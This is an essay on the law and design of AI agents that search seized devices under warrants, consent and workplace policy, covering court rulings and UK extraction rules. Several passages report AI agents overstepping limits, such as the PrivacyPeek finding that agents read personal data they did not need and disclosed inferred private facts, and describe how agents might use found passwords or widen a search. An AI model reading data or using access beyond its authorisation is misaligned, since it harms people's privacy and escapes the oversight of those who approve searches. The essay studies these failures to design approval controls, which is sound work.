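Daniel Richman, a law professor, is a friend of James Comey, the former FBI director. In 2017 Richman agreed to let the government copy his computer, but only to find and remove four memos Comey had written. In 2019 and 2020 investigators got four warrants to search that copy and his email and iCloud accounts for particular categories of evidence about leaks. They closed the case in 2021 without charging anyone. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Richman v. United States*, they had not separated the files the warrants covered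 from the rest, and they kept everything.

In September 2025 investigators searched the files again without a new warrant, this time to find out whether Comey had lied to Congress about using Richman as a source for news stories. They used some of what they found to obtain an indictment of Comey, which a court later dismissed. A magistrate judge in Comey's case, William Fitzpatrick, criticised the government for believing it could rummage through the material whenever it chose. According to CBS News, he suggested that investigators should have sought a new warrant, which would probably have been narrower than the old ones.

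Richman asked a court in Washington for his data back. On 12 December 2025, in *Richman v. United States*, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment both by searching the files without a warrant and by keeping complete copies for so long. The government objected that returning the files could damage its case against Comey, but she rejected this as a reason to deny Richman a remedy. She ordered the government to return every copy and anything derived from the files. She let it deposit one sealed copy with a federal court in Virginia, which investigators may access only with a valid warrant and a court order.

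The government then asked to keep more. On 23 December the judge largely refused, reasoning that investigators who had never separated out the relevant files could not rely on the old warrants to keep any of those files. Four days later she refused to let officials review the data for classified information without a new warrant. After several extensions, the government certified on 28 January 2026 that it had complied. In February the judge allowed it to delete some remaining material. The docket shows no appeal through April 2026.

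Litigation around the case continues. Bower (2026) reports in *A “Grand” Embarrassment at the Justice Department* that CNN is asking the court to unseal records of the dispute. In a November filing in that case, Richman accused the Justice Department of using a separate grand jury investigation in Florida to harass him.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and its facts were unusually bad for the government. In *United States v. Ganias* (2016), which also involved old copies of computer data, the full Second Circuit avoided deciding whether keeping them was unconstitutional. But *Richman* is a clear warning to investigators who use agents. An agent that has indexed a phone leaves behind summaries, lists of contacts and a searchable index, all of which seem to be "derived from" the files. Keeping the index after deleting the original copy would be hard to reconcile with the order.

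Granick cites a government letter about BIDMAS, a central FBI database. The bureau had apparently loaded all the data from an email warrant into it. Agents then searched that data hundreds of times in ways the warrant did not authorise, including for other investigations. A police force that gives an AI agent access to its whole evidence store risks the same result. The agent should have access only to the copies that the current warrant covers.

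### The European Union and *Landeck*

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on police searches of phones in *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (C-548/21) on 4 October 2024. Austrian customs officers had found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to a man. Police seized his phone and tried twice, unsuccessfully, to unlock it without permission from a judge or prosecutor. They kept no record of the attempts and didn't tell him about them. He found out only when he challenged the seizure in court.

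The court held that EU data protection law applies even to a failed attempt to unlock a phone, rejecting the contrary argument of Austria and several other governments. It reasoned that police who try to unlock a phone are trying to obtain the data on it, and that the owner needs protection before they succeed. The law therefore also covers an agent that tests passwords on an encrypted backup, even if it never reads a message.

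The offence carried at most a year in prison, and the Austrian court had asked whether police could search phones only for serious crimes. The Court of Justice declined to go that far, since it would leave many offences unpunished. But access to a phone can reveal almost everything about a person's private life, so the court set conditions:

- National law must define the circumstances for access precisely enough, including the kinds or categories of offence.
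- The search must be proportionate. The seriousness of the offence counts heavily, along with the importance of the data to the investigation and the link between the phone's owner and the offence.
- A court or an independent administrative body must review the request beforehand, and must have the power to refuse or restrict access.
- In a properly justified emergency, police may go ahead first, but the review must follow quickly.
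- Police must tell the person the grounds for the authorisation once doing so can no longer jeopardise the investigation.

CG already knew that police had his phone, so the court saw no apparent reason to keep the attempts to unlock it from him.

The reviewing body must be independent of the investigation, but it need not be a judge. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone records. A detective who approves an AI agent's requests would not qualify either.

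*Landeck* requires more of police than the American rules do in two respects. First, a US judge who finds probable cause and a specific enough warrant doesn't ordinarily consider whether the offence is too minor to justify searching a phone. Second, American officers who seize a phone under a warrant must normally leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt, but the owner learns little from these about later searches of the data. *Landeck* requires police to tell the owner why access to the data itself was authorised. But like an ordinary American warrant, the judgment doesn't prescribe how police should search once they have permission.

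### Warrants carried out by an AI agent

No court appears to have ruled yet on a warrant carried out by an AI agent, and no American or EU statute appears to address such warrants specifically. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) says the case law on AI and surveillance is still in its "nascency". Most of the federal cases it discusses concern licence plate cameras, and it does not cover searches of seized devices.

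Legislation offers little more guidance. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* notes that the White House's March 2026 recommendations for AI legislation never mention the Fourth Amendment. It points to model legislation that would require escalating judicial approval at each stage of a "reverse search", in which police start with a place or a search term and work back to a suspect, as in *Chatrie*. The EU's AI Act classes some police systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, but it doesn't specify how the terms of a search authorisation bind an agent.

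A warrant limits what police may do whichever tool they use, so the existing rules still apply. Courts will have to decide whether an agent opening a file counts as a search if no person has seen the contents yet, and whether a judge should see the agent's instructions before signing the warrant. Police can already work out what to do when an agent reaches the limit of its warrant. Suppose the warrant for Maria's phone covers messages to the competitor in March, and one of them mentions a deal made in January. The January messages may well be the best evidence in the case, but the investigator can't approve opening them, because only a judge can widen the warrant. The agent should report the March message, and the investigator can use it to apply for a new warrant.

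## When is consent enough, and whose consent?

The investigator can't approve opening Maria's January messages, but Maria may be able to agree to it herself. In the United States, police don't need a warrant for a search covered by someone's valid consent. In Europe, investigators usually need another legal ground even when the person consents.

Valid consent is voluntary and informed, covers a particular search, and can be withdrawn. Under American constitutional law, though, what the person knew matters little. European data protection law sets such a high standard for consent that police and employers can seldom rely on it alone.

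### "Can I have a look at your phone?"

In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), a police officer in California stopped a car with six men in it and asked to search it. Joe Alcala, whose brother owned the car, replied "Sure, go ahead", and officers found stolen cheques under a seat. The cheques helped convict another passenger, Robert Bustamonte, whom the officer had not asked. The U.S. Supreme Court held that when a person isn't in custody, the prosecution must show that consent was voluntary given all the circumstances, but doesn't have to prove that the person knew they could refuse.

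In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the scope of consent to a search depends on what a typical reasonable person would have understood from the conversation between the officer and the suspect. An officer told Enio Jimeno that he suspected there were drugs in the car, and Jimeno let him search it. The officer opened a folded paper bag on the floor and found cocaine. The Court decided that Jimeno's consent covered the bag because he had set no limits, he knew what the officer was looking for, and people generally carry drugs in some kind of container. It thought his consent probably wouldn't have covered breaking open a locked briefcase. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that agreeing to a search of a car doesn't mean agreeing to a search of the closed containers inside it.

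Suppose a detective mentions the leak to Maria and asks, "Can I have a look at your phone?" She unlocks it and hands it over. She probably expects the detective to scroll through some recent messages while she waits, and probably doesn't expect police to copy the phone, recover deleted photographs and have an AI agent read everything.

The government could reply that Maria set no limits, and that under *Jimeno* police needn't ask again for each container. But the conversation was about a look, and a Tennessee court opinion recognises that a person can limit consent by time, duration, area or "intensity of police activity", either expressly or by implication. An agent that reads all 9,000 messages searches far more intensively than a detective scrolling by hand. Maria's silence during the search would also mean little, because she couldn't see what the agent was opening. In *People v Gomez*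 (2005), the New York Court of Appeals reversed a decision that had relied on a driver's failure to set limits or object while an officer used a crowbar on his car.

Maria should therefore win this argument today, though she may have less protection under *Jimeno* in future. Its test depends on what people typically understand, and once everybody knows that police use AI agents, consenting to "a look" may come to include letting an agent look.

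A signed form can prevent disputes over what was said, but a vague one can leave the phone's owner worse off. In 2016 George Burch let police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, download data from his phone while they investigated a vehicle incident. The officer had asked about text messages, but the form allowed police to search the phone without limiting them to messages, and they copied all of it. Two months later a sheriff's office investigating a murder found the copy and searched it. In *State v. Burch* (2021), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed the evidence because it saw no police misconduct that excluding the evidence would deter. It didn't decide whether the searches were lawful.

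Withdrawing consent may not stop police from using a copy they already have. In *United States v. Megahed* (2009), a federal trial court in Florida allowed evidence from a copy of a family's hard drive, even though investigators had examined the copy after the father withdrew his consent.

### Victims' and witnesses' phones in the UK

Police in England and Wales used to ask people who reported rape and other crimes to sign a form consenting to a search of their phones. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the practice and found in *Mobile phone data extraction by police forces in England and Wales* (2020) that forces often extracted too much data and relied on consent that didn't meet the legal standard. The police chiefs' model form warned complainants that if they refused, "it may not be possible for the investigation or prosecution to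 continue". According to a prosecution inspectorate, lack of consent for such material had played a part in dropping eight of 45 cases in which the complainant was otherwise cooperating fully.

The regulator doubted that consent could be informed, because few people remember everything on their phone. It also doubted that consent could be free when someone feared losing the case or had just suffered a violent crime. Withdrawing consent was also a problem, because police may have a legal duty to keep evidence they have already collected. The regulator accepted that consent is more meaningful when the search is narrower.

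In one police force, forensic staff who couldn't find what the detective wanted would make a fuller download without further authorisation. An AI agent that tries another approach whenever one fails could do the same in seconds.

The regulator recommended that police justify searches as "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, which means considering less intrusive methods first. Police should still seek the owner's cooperation. The regulator also called for a statutory code of practice.

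Under Part 2, Chapter 3 of the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022*, in force since November 2022, police may extract information from a device if someone who ordinarily uses it has voluntarily handed it over and agreed to the extraction. In a criminal investigation, the officer must reasonably believe that the device holds information relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, and the extraction must be necessary and proportionate. If the extraction might also pick up unnecessary information, the officer must be satisfied that no other method would avoid that risk, or that using one isn't reasonably practicable.

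Officers must not put undue pressure on the person, and must give them a written notice that covers:

- what information the police want
- why they want it
- what they will do with it
- the person's right to refuse
- an assurance that police won't end the investigation merely because of a refusal

The person then confirms their agreement in writing, or orally if they can't write. A parent or guardian normally decides for a child. Police can go ahead without agreement in a few cases, such as when the phone's user is missing and at risk of serious harm.

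The Victims' Commissioner's *Short briefing data extraction clauses* criticised the bill for leaving victims' safeguards to guidance, which police largely ignored. The Act as passed makes the written notice and the ban on pressure statutory.

The UK government's code of practice, *Extraction of information from electronic devices* (2022), says that undue pressure includes making someone feel that police will drop the case if they refuse. Officers should look first at the suspect's device and consider taking screenshots if they need only a few messages. The code says that extracting a phone's full contents and reviewing all of them is highly unlikely to be proportionate in most cases. A more senior officer should approve each extraction. If a new line of enquiry goes beyond what the person agreed to, police need a new notice and a new agreement.

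When a phone can't be copied selectively, the code requires police to restrict their review of the excess data, and this duty matters most for an AI agent. Suppose a woman reports threats from her former partner and agrees to let police extract their WhatsApp messages from May. If one message mentions a voice note she sent to her sister, the agent should report the reference but not open the voice note unless she agrees to the wider search. The agent also can't fetch more messages from the internet through an app that is still logged in, because the power covers only information stored on the device.

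The Act uses the word "agreement" because, according to the code, handing over a phone voluntarily doesn't amount to consent under data protection law. Police need the person's agreement to use this power, and they can process the sensitive data they find only when strictly necessary, so a victim who tells them to "take whatever you need" hasn't given them a legal basis for reading everything.

People can withdraw their agreement. In Scotland they can do so by contacting the investigating officer, calling 101 or going to a police station, according to Police Scotland. If police have not yet extracted any data, they return the device and take none. If they have already extracted data, they may have to keep some of it, because the defence may be entitled to it. But police can keep a copy without having an agent continue to read it, so it makes sense to stop the agent as soon as the person withdraws,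 and restart it only if police have another legal power to continue.

It is hard to tell how well these rules work. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Mobile phone data extraction by police forces in England and Wales* (2021), a follow-up to its first investigation, described a "fragmented response" to the earlier recommendations. Police did replace their forms, and the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police update notice for permission to search for relevant information* announced a new notice, with an easy-read version, after consultation with victims' groups. But in May 2022 the regulator found that police were still telling victims to consent to handing over "extraordinary amounts of information", according to ITV News' *'Change needed' to stop victims being treated as suspects* (2022). This finding shows why the new law was needed, but it came six months before the new power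 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

A later government-commissioned review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher examined how prosecutors share digital evidence with the defence. According to the New Law Journal's *Disclosure recommendations for data-heavy cases*, Fisher recommended greater use of AI. He also recommended that, in the most data-heavy cases, prosecutors give the court full details of any search technology they planned to use. A judge could then ask about an agent's instructions before the agent had read much of the material.

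### Employees

An employee under suspicion cannot easily refuse a search, because the employer may take refusal as a sign of guilt. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers it problematic for employers to rely on consent because employees are unlikely to give it freely. Its 2020 guidelines allow exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences for the employee. For example, an employer can ask staff to appear in a film if those who decline can work at an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day.

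European employers generally rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The employer identifies a genuine interest, such as finding out who leaked a design, and shows that the search is necessary to pursue it. It then weighs that interest against those of the people whose data it will process. Sensitive data, such as medical information, needs a further legal ground. Maria's employer therefore usually doesn't need her signature, but it has to justify the search.

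The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) shows what that justification involves. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account for personal purposes, the employer produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and intimate messages to his fiancée, and then dismissed him.

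Bărbulescu had signed rules that banned personal use of company computers. The court still found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had failed to protect his private life. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company warned him in advance that it might read his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The judges wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They set out six factors for national courts to consider, and these apply fairly easily to an agent.

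| Factor in *Bărbulescu* | What it could mean for an agent on Maria's laptop |
|---|---|
| Whether the employer gave clear notice beforehand | A policy that mentions "monitoring" may not tell staff that software will read whole messages |
| How far the monitoring went and how many people saw the results | Reading every message is much more intrusive than checking senders and dates |
| Whether the employer had a legitimate reason | A specific suspicion of a leak justifies more than general curiosity about staff |
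| Whether a less intrusive method was available | The agent should check the company's mail server before it opens personal files |
| What the consequences were for the employee | Using a private message to discipline Maria for something unrelated would be hard to defend |
| Whether there were adequate safeguards | The agent should not open the content of messages unless Maria had notice that this could happen |

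Whether an employer may open a file can also depend on how the employee labelled it. In *Libert v. France* (2018), the same court accepted that a French railway company could open files on an employee's work computer. French law protected files that employees had clearly marked as private, but this employee had labelled his files "personal data", which the French courts considered too ambiguous. An agent could check for such labels before opening anything, although many employees won't know to use them.

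American employers rely mainly on their own policies, which typically state that staff should expect no privacy on company equipment. Courts often treat continued use of the equipment as implied consent. Some states require more. Since 2022, New York has required employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it.

Even a broad workplace policy may not cover an employee's personal accounts. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), an employer found a former employee's Hotmail password saved on a work computer and used it to read his email. The company's policy covered anything sent or stored on its systems, but a federal court in New York held that it didn't authorise access to messages on Microsoft's servers. The judge compared the saved password to a house key left on a front desk, which doesn't entitle the finder to search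 the house. For the same reason, an agent that finds saved passwords on Maria's laptop should not use them.

American courts mostly ask whether the company's written policy covered the files. European courts also ask whether the employer needed to read them, so an agent that follows that policy could still break European law.

### The people nobody asked

Maria's phone also contains her brother's messages about money, a friend's account of a miscarriage and a colleague's complaints about their manager. Maria can agree to a search of her phone, but the Information Commissioner's Office concluded in 2020 that a phone's owner can't consent on behalf of others under UK data protection law. In its 2021 follow-up, the office added that an owner can't simply give this data away, because the other people have the same data protection rights as those directly involved in the investigation. Police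 can't realistically ask everyone for consent either, since they don't know whose information is on the phone until they start reading.

Most American courts hold that someone who sends a message loses Fourth Amendment protection for the copy on the recipient's phone, so the recipient's consent is enough. Canada's Supreme Court took a different view in *R. v. Marakah* (2017). Police had found Nour Marakah's messages about illegal guns on an accomplice's phone, and the court held that he could still expect privacy in the conversation and could challenge the search.

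Searching a phone can have serious consequences for people who never held it. *Revealed* (Kishtwari, 2026) describes a police raid in Greater Manchester in which officers seized the devices of an activist called Lena (not her real name). They took no further action against her, but deleted Signal messages from her devices later appeared in the evidence against two other activists, one of whom had written to her. The police did not rely on consent to seize the devices, but Lena's consent would have exposed the same conversations.

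The UK government's code lets one regular user of a shared device, such as a family laptop, hand it over. If another user objects, the officer must weigh both people's rights against the need for the search, but only the person who volunteered the device can withdraw the agreement.

Contacting everyone in Maria's messages would tell her friends and family that she was under investigation, and might alert an accomplice. The practical alternative is to justify the intrusion on other people separately and keep it small. The agent can limit itself to opening conversations with named people, hide the names of others in its report, and avoid building profiles of Maria's contacts. Maria can help by agreeing to a narrow search, which protects her friends even though she can't consent for them.

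A narrow search can also miss evidence that would clear someone. The colleague's messages might show that the manager, not Maria, sent the designs. Investigators in England and Wales must pursue reasonable lines of enquiry whether they point towards or away from a suspect. The agent therefore needs a way to ask for a wider search when it has a specific reason, such as a message in which the competitor's sales director mentions the manager by name.

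The UK's written notice is a good starting point for a consent form, but its readers may not imagine that software will choose which files to open. For an agent's search, the form would also have to state:

- **What the agent may open:** the device, people, dates and types of data, and whether these include deleted files, backups or online accounts.
- **How it will search:** that an AI agent will read the content, what question the investigator will give it, and whether the data will go to an outside company.
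- **What investigators will see:** extracts, summaries, and any conclusions the agent draws about things that nobody wrote down.
- **When police or the employer must ask again:** any new person, period or purpose, including evidence of a different offence.
- **How to withdraw:** whom to contact, how quickly the agent will stop, and what will happen to the copy, the index and the agent's notes.
- **Other people's information:** that the signature doesn't give their consent, and how the investigator will limit what the agent reads about them.

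For Maria, the first item could be that the agent will open only her messages with the competitor's sales director from 1 January to 31 March. If one of those messages mentions a payment to her brother, the investigator can ask her to agree to a search of her messages with him. Her agreement would still not cover his bank statements in the shared folder, even if her phone can open them.

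## At what points should the agent stop and ask?

A warrant, workplace policy or signed form sets the limits of a search, but an agent can still open far more than it needs within those limits. The requirement of proportionality is supposed to prevent this, and courts usually apply it to a search as a whole. An agent may open hundreds of files in an hour, and nobody can weigh the aim against the intrusion for each one. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which steps change the intrusion enough to need a new decision.

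### What forensic agents ask about now

Valhuntir is an investigation platform built, like Protocol SIFT, around the SIFT Workstation. Its makers call it a public beta for testing features and don't consider it ready for real case data, but its approval rules are strict. According to AppliedIR's *Architecture*, the agent can only draft findings, and a human examiner must approve each one with a password that the agent can't read. The software then signs the approved text so that later tampering can be detected. The software also blocks a short list of destructive commands, and a person must confirm at the terminal to unlock the evidence folder for writing.

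Reading needs no such approval. In the twelve-step workflow in AppliedIR's *User Guide*, the agent can register, index and search the evidence and run forensic programs on it, with human review at step eleven. As with Protocol SIFT, this review comes after the agent has read the files. The software logs every tool call. AppliedIR's *Valhuntir* warns that in the Lite version, the agent can ignore the forensic rules.

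In 2026, SANS published two frameworks for using AI, one for digital forensics and one for incident response. Sleuth Kit Labs' *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks* explains that the forensic one divides an investigation into six phases, from identification to reporting, and labels each "AI recommended", "AI optional" or "AI never". Heather Barnhart, who led the work, says in Digital Forensics Now's *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* that AI may help with triage because it can find leads, but it may never validate evidence or decide who did something. She also wants examiners to disclose the prompt that produced a result.

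These are sensible rules about whether evidence is reliable, and SANS likewise presents the frameworks as a way to preserve accountability, validation and the integrity of evidence. But when AI is recommended for a whole phase, such as triage, an examiner still doesn't know what the agent may open during it, for example whether it may look through a folder of medical scans.

General guidance on agents mostly exempts reading from approval too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes reading a file as a reversible action that generally needs no approval, unlike deleting a file or sending an email. The instructions for the research agent in *Magentic-UI* (2025) require approval to open a file that seems malicious, but not to open files in general. Claude Code, which Protocol SIFT uses, reads files without asking by default but asks before most shell commands and edits, according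 to Anthropic.

Reading files leaves them intact for their owner, but it can't be undone for the person they describe. Barnhart's rule of thumb is that AI shouldn't be used for steps that nobody can undo. She is talking about evidence, but the rule applies at least as well to reading private letters.

The open-source project *AI-Assisted Forensics* goes to the opposite extreme. Its assistant receives only the extracts an investigator chooses to share and can't run tools or access the evidence itself. That protects data subjects about as well as the old laboratory expert did, but loses most of the speed of using an agent. Claude Code's permission rules offer a workable middle course. Organisations can add "ask" rules, which make Claude Code prompt before it uses a particular tool or command, and "deny" rules, which block it. The software around the model applies these rules regardless of what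 the model attempts, but someone still has to write them with personal data in mind.

Leaving this choice to the agent doesn't work well. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 invented office tasks. The agents read personal data they didn't need in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. In one task, the user asked for a scholarship report in Word format, and a spreadsheet with the same name contained details of psychiatric treatment. Five of the agents were also tested with an instruction to respect privacy, and each still read unneeded personal data more than half as often as without it.

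All ten models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. However, the agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more data they didn't need. The tasks were also easier to judge than an investigation because the researchers knew in advance which data was necessary. An agent looking for a leak can much more easily justify opening another file.

### Seven triggers

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent told to seek approval before consequential actions may not reliably identify them. It is safer to tie each approval point to a sign that ordinary software can detect. The seven triggers below come from the legal limits in the earlier sections and the ways agents overreach.

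| The agent stops before it … | Sign that software can often detect first |
|---|---|
| moves from metadata to content | The command would return text or images, not just names and dates |
| reads intimate, medical or similarly sensitive data | A health or dating app, a clinic's email domain, a telling folder name |
| reads privileged material | A lawyer or law firm among the senders and recipients |
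| turns to an uninvolved person | A conversation or folder belonging to someone the authorisation doesn't name |
| pursues a new purpose or offence | Search terms unrelated to the original question |
| uses credentials found in the evidence | A login attempt, or a connection to anything outside the copy |
| sends data to an outside model provider | The model runs on a server the organisation doesn't control |

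The agent should stop and ask before it moves from reading metadata to opening files. A file's contents usually reveal far more than its metadata, and by this point the agent can often explain why it needs that file and not others. Asking about each file separately would create too many requests, so one approval should normally cover a described group of files.

**Sensitive data.** Reading sensitive data does harm even if the investigator never uses what the agent found. Files without sensitive names can still reveal sensitive facts. In some of the tasks Zhang and colleagues set, an agent could infer a private fact from records, such as a pregnancy from a list of purchases. When the researchers questioned the agents afterwards, the agents disclosed the private fact in 53% of these cases on average, the highest rate for any type of task. An agent should therefore also stop and ask before combining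 harmless-looking records into a conclusion about someone's health or sex life.

Confidentiality labels do not reliably stop agents from disclosing data. In some tasks, the researchers put a confidentiality warning inside the sensitive data. Five of the ten agents were noticeably more likely to disclose the protected information when questioned later in these tasks than in the others, and only three were noticeably less likely. If Maria has marked a folder "private", the software around the agent has to act on the label, because the model may fail to do so.

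**Privileged material.** The law protects communications with a lawyer so that people can get honest legal advice. An investigator who has read the other side's strategy can't forget it, and an agent could do similar damage by using the strategy to choose which files to read next. The agent should set the item aside unopened for a filter team, instead of asking the investigator for a yes or no as it would for most of the other triggers.

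The agent also should not decide for itself whether something is privileged. HeplerBroom's *Generative AI* discusses *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal court refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool. Protection depends on factors such as confidentiality, purpose and whether a lawyer directed the work. JD Supra's *Do You Waive Privilege by Using AI?* interprets the ruling to mean that lawyers must request or oversee AI searches to keep one form of protection. If Maria's laptop holds a chatbot conversation about her legal position, its privilege may depend on whether her lawyer told her to have it, which the file might not show.

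The agent should stop and ask before it makes an uninvolved person, such as Maria's brother, a subject of the search by opening his folder or searching for him by name. He doesn't know about the search, so he can't object to it, and no one has considered whether there is reason to look at him. The agent will inevitably come across his name, but stopping each time would achieve nothing.

The agent should stop and ask when **the purpose changes or a new offence appears**. The approver agreed to an intrusion because of a particular suspicion, and a different suspicion may not justify it. If an agent tracing a leak notices what looks like expenses fraud, it should do what the officer in *Walser* did and not pursue the second offence until someone with the power to widen the search agrees. Software often can't detect this trigger in advance, because the agent has to read something to notice the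 second offence.

**Credentials found in the evidence.** A password saved on the copied laptop can let an agent log in to a live account in seconds. The agent should be free to report that the account exists, but not to log in, because the legal authorisation usually covers the laptop and not the account. The account may also hold more data than the laptop, including newer material and files shared with other people. When Barnhart tried Cellebrite's Genesis on practice data, it suggested investigating a Google Drive that the fictional suspect had shared. Barnhart thought this a useful clue but wouldn't let AI collect the evidence, and warned that some leads will be ones "you don't have legal authority to look at".

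**An outside model provider.** If the model runs in the cloud, everything the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model. AppliedIR advises users to load only data they are willing to send to their AI provider. That is a demanding condition for investigators. Barnhart wants evidence kept in a secure, offline environment and says examiners can't simply feed it to ChatGPT. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) argues that police can't be allowed to upload confidential case data to any third party, which favours models that run on the investigators' own machines.

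Employers also have a selfish reason to be careful. Maria's laptop may contain advice from the company's own lawyers, and disclosing it to a third party can waive privilege, according to Mondaq's discussion of a ruling on AI tools. The agent needs this approval before it starts, because opening the first file sends its text outside the company.

### Sorting items into visible, sealed and uncertain

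Another design lets the AI read the items but restricts what the investigator sees, rather than requiring approval before the AI opens them. In *From Mass Extraction To Ethical Triage*, Hossain and Islam propose giving a language model a case narrative that includes the timeline, the people and the suspicious signs. The model uses the narrative to judge whether each item is relevant. The investigator sees the relevant items, irrelevant ones are sealed, and uncertain ones go to a person for review. Investigators could still reach sealed items, but only through controlled, recorded access.

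This arrangement is attractive if intrusion begins when a person sees something, because Maria's messages to her sister would stay sealed without anyone having to read them first. On the European view, the model has still processed all of her data, so sealing reduces the intrusion, but authorisation is still needed at the outset.

The greater worry is that the model will seal evidence that clears a suspect. Investigators write the case narrative, so it will tend to reflect their theory. If the narrative is about Maria sending designs to a competitor, a message showing her manager at the office late one evening may look irrelevant, though Maria's lawyer would consider it relevant. Hossain and Islam recognise the danger and want a person to review items whenever the model has low confidence. But that review would miss evidence the model wrongly seals with high confidence, an error that is likely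 if the narrative itself is mistaken.

Hossain and Islam report 70% accuracy in their initial experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. If that rate applied to 310 files, the model would sort about 93 of them wrongly. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whom the mistakes harm. Showing the investigator an irrelevant message harms Maria's privacy, but if a relevant one is sealed, she may lose the job or, in a criminal case, her liberty.

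A larger model would probably do better, but sealing should remain reversible however accurate the model is. The investigator can give the defence a list of sealed items and let them request particular ones. The list can include dates and senders where these reveal nothing private about other people. Someone outside the investigation can also open a random sample to check what the model has sealed. The narrative should include at least one explanation in which the suspect is innocent, so that the model is more likely to surface evidence for it.

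### A simple rule for asking

The triggers are too coarse to cover many cases in which the agent isn't sure whether a file is in scope. A simple calculation shows what matters in these cases, though it is only an illustration and applies only within the law's limits.

Let *p* be the chance that the material is outside scope, *H* the harm of reading it if it is, and *C* the cost of asking. If the agent goes ahead, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it asks, it causes a delay worth *C*, and a careful approver prevents the harm. So the agent should ask when

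*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose asking takes three minutes of someone's time, which counts as 3 points of harm. A work spreadsheet has a 2% chance of being out of scope, and reading it would then do 10 points of harm. The expected harm is 0.2 points, less than the harm of asking, so the agent opens it. A message to Maria's sister has a 70% chance of being out of scope, and reading it would then do 200 points of harm. The expected harm is 140 points, so the agent asks first.

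*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) develops this idea further. At each moment, an agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act. It scores each option by its benefits minus weighted penalties for interrupting, asking, making errors and intruding on privacy. When the agent doesn't know whether it has authorisation, it may not act on outside systems, however high the score, but it may still ask for permission. In an investigation, authorisation must also take priority over the score. If a warrant covers messages only through March, the agent may not open April's messages, whatever the value of *C*.

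The rule goes wrong if the agent applies it one file at a time. Suppose the agent finds 38 personal messages, each with a 50% chance of being out of scope and 4 points of harm if it is. The expected harm of reading each message is 2 points, less than the 3-point burden of asking, so the agent would open all 38 without asking, for a total expected harm of 76 points. The agent should therefore add up the harm over a natural group, such as a conversation or a folder, before comparing it with the burden of asking once. Even this total understates the harm, because messages read together can reveal things that no single message does.

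Nobody knows how to measure *H*. There is no accepted number for the harm of having a stranger's software read about a miscarriage, and the same message might embarrass one person slightly and put another in danger. An assistant that books a user's travel can learn from complaints, because the person it interrupts is generally the person whose privacy it might invade. In an investigation, though, the investigator bears *C*, in delay and irritation, while Maria and her sister, who have no part in the calculation, bear *H* and may never find out. An organisation that sets both numbers will be tempted to set *H* too low, even if it acts in good faith.

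The agent's estimate of *p* isn't much more trustworthy, given how often the agents in the *PrivacyPeek* tests read things they didn't need. The rule also assumes that the approver answers correctly. If the approver catches only one bad request in ten, asking prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, so an agent following the rule would ask less often, which is a perverse response to a careless approver.

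For these reasons, it is better not to let an agent use its own calculation to override a trigger. By setting a trigger, people have in effect decided in advance that *p* × *H* is high enough in that kind of case to require asking. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that a workflow's owner, rather than the agent, set the workflow's minimum scope together with a data steward, a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field. The rule is useful for cases that no trigger covers and for deciding how to group requests.

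### A leak inquiry in three decisions

Suppose Maria's laptop holds 400,000 files (all numbers here are invented), not counting the phone backup, which stays closed. Most of the files belong to Windows and installed programs. The suspected leak took place between January and March, and limiting the search to those dates, which uses only metadata, leaves 6,200 files. Software then searches these for the competitor's name and the reference numbers of the missing designs, and lists 310 matches. Sorted by file type, folder and sender, the matches are 260 work documents, 38 personal messages and 12 possible letters from a lawyer.

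The agent could ask before it opens each of the 310 items. At two minutes a request, that would take more than ten hours, most of it spent on the 260 work documents, for which the answer would almost always be yes. If a message from Maria's clinic came up as request 207, approval fatigue might well have set in by then.

The agent could instead get one approval at the start and open everything. That is quick, but the approver would not know that the search would turn up 38 personal messages or who had sent them.

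Three decisions avoid both problems:

1. **The opening authorisation.** Before the agent starts, the approver fixes the question, the dates and the search terms, and decides whether the model may run on an outside company's servers. The approver lets the agent read the content of matching work documents, and rules out the phone backup and any saved passwords.
2. **The 38 personal messages.** The agent lists them by date and correspondent, with the term that each one matched, and asks which it may open.
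3. **The 12 possible lawyer's letters.** The agent hands them over unopened to a filter team. The decision is about where they go, and the investigator doesn't get the option of reading them.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing versions of the first two. Some agents present a plan for a single approval instead of prompting at every step, and some coding tools ask the user for a specific additional permission. A request can also let the approver give different answers for different messages. The approver might let the agent open nine messages between Maria and the competitor's sales director, but refuse 24 between Maria and her family. If the remaining five are from an unknown number, the approver might tell the agent to check it against the company's contact list before asking again.

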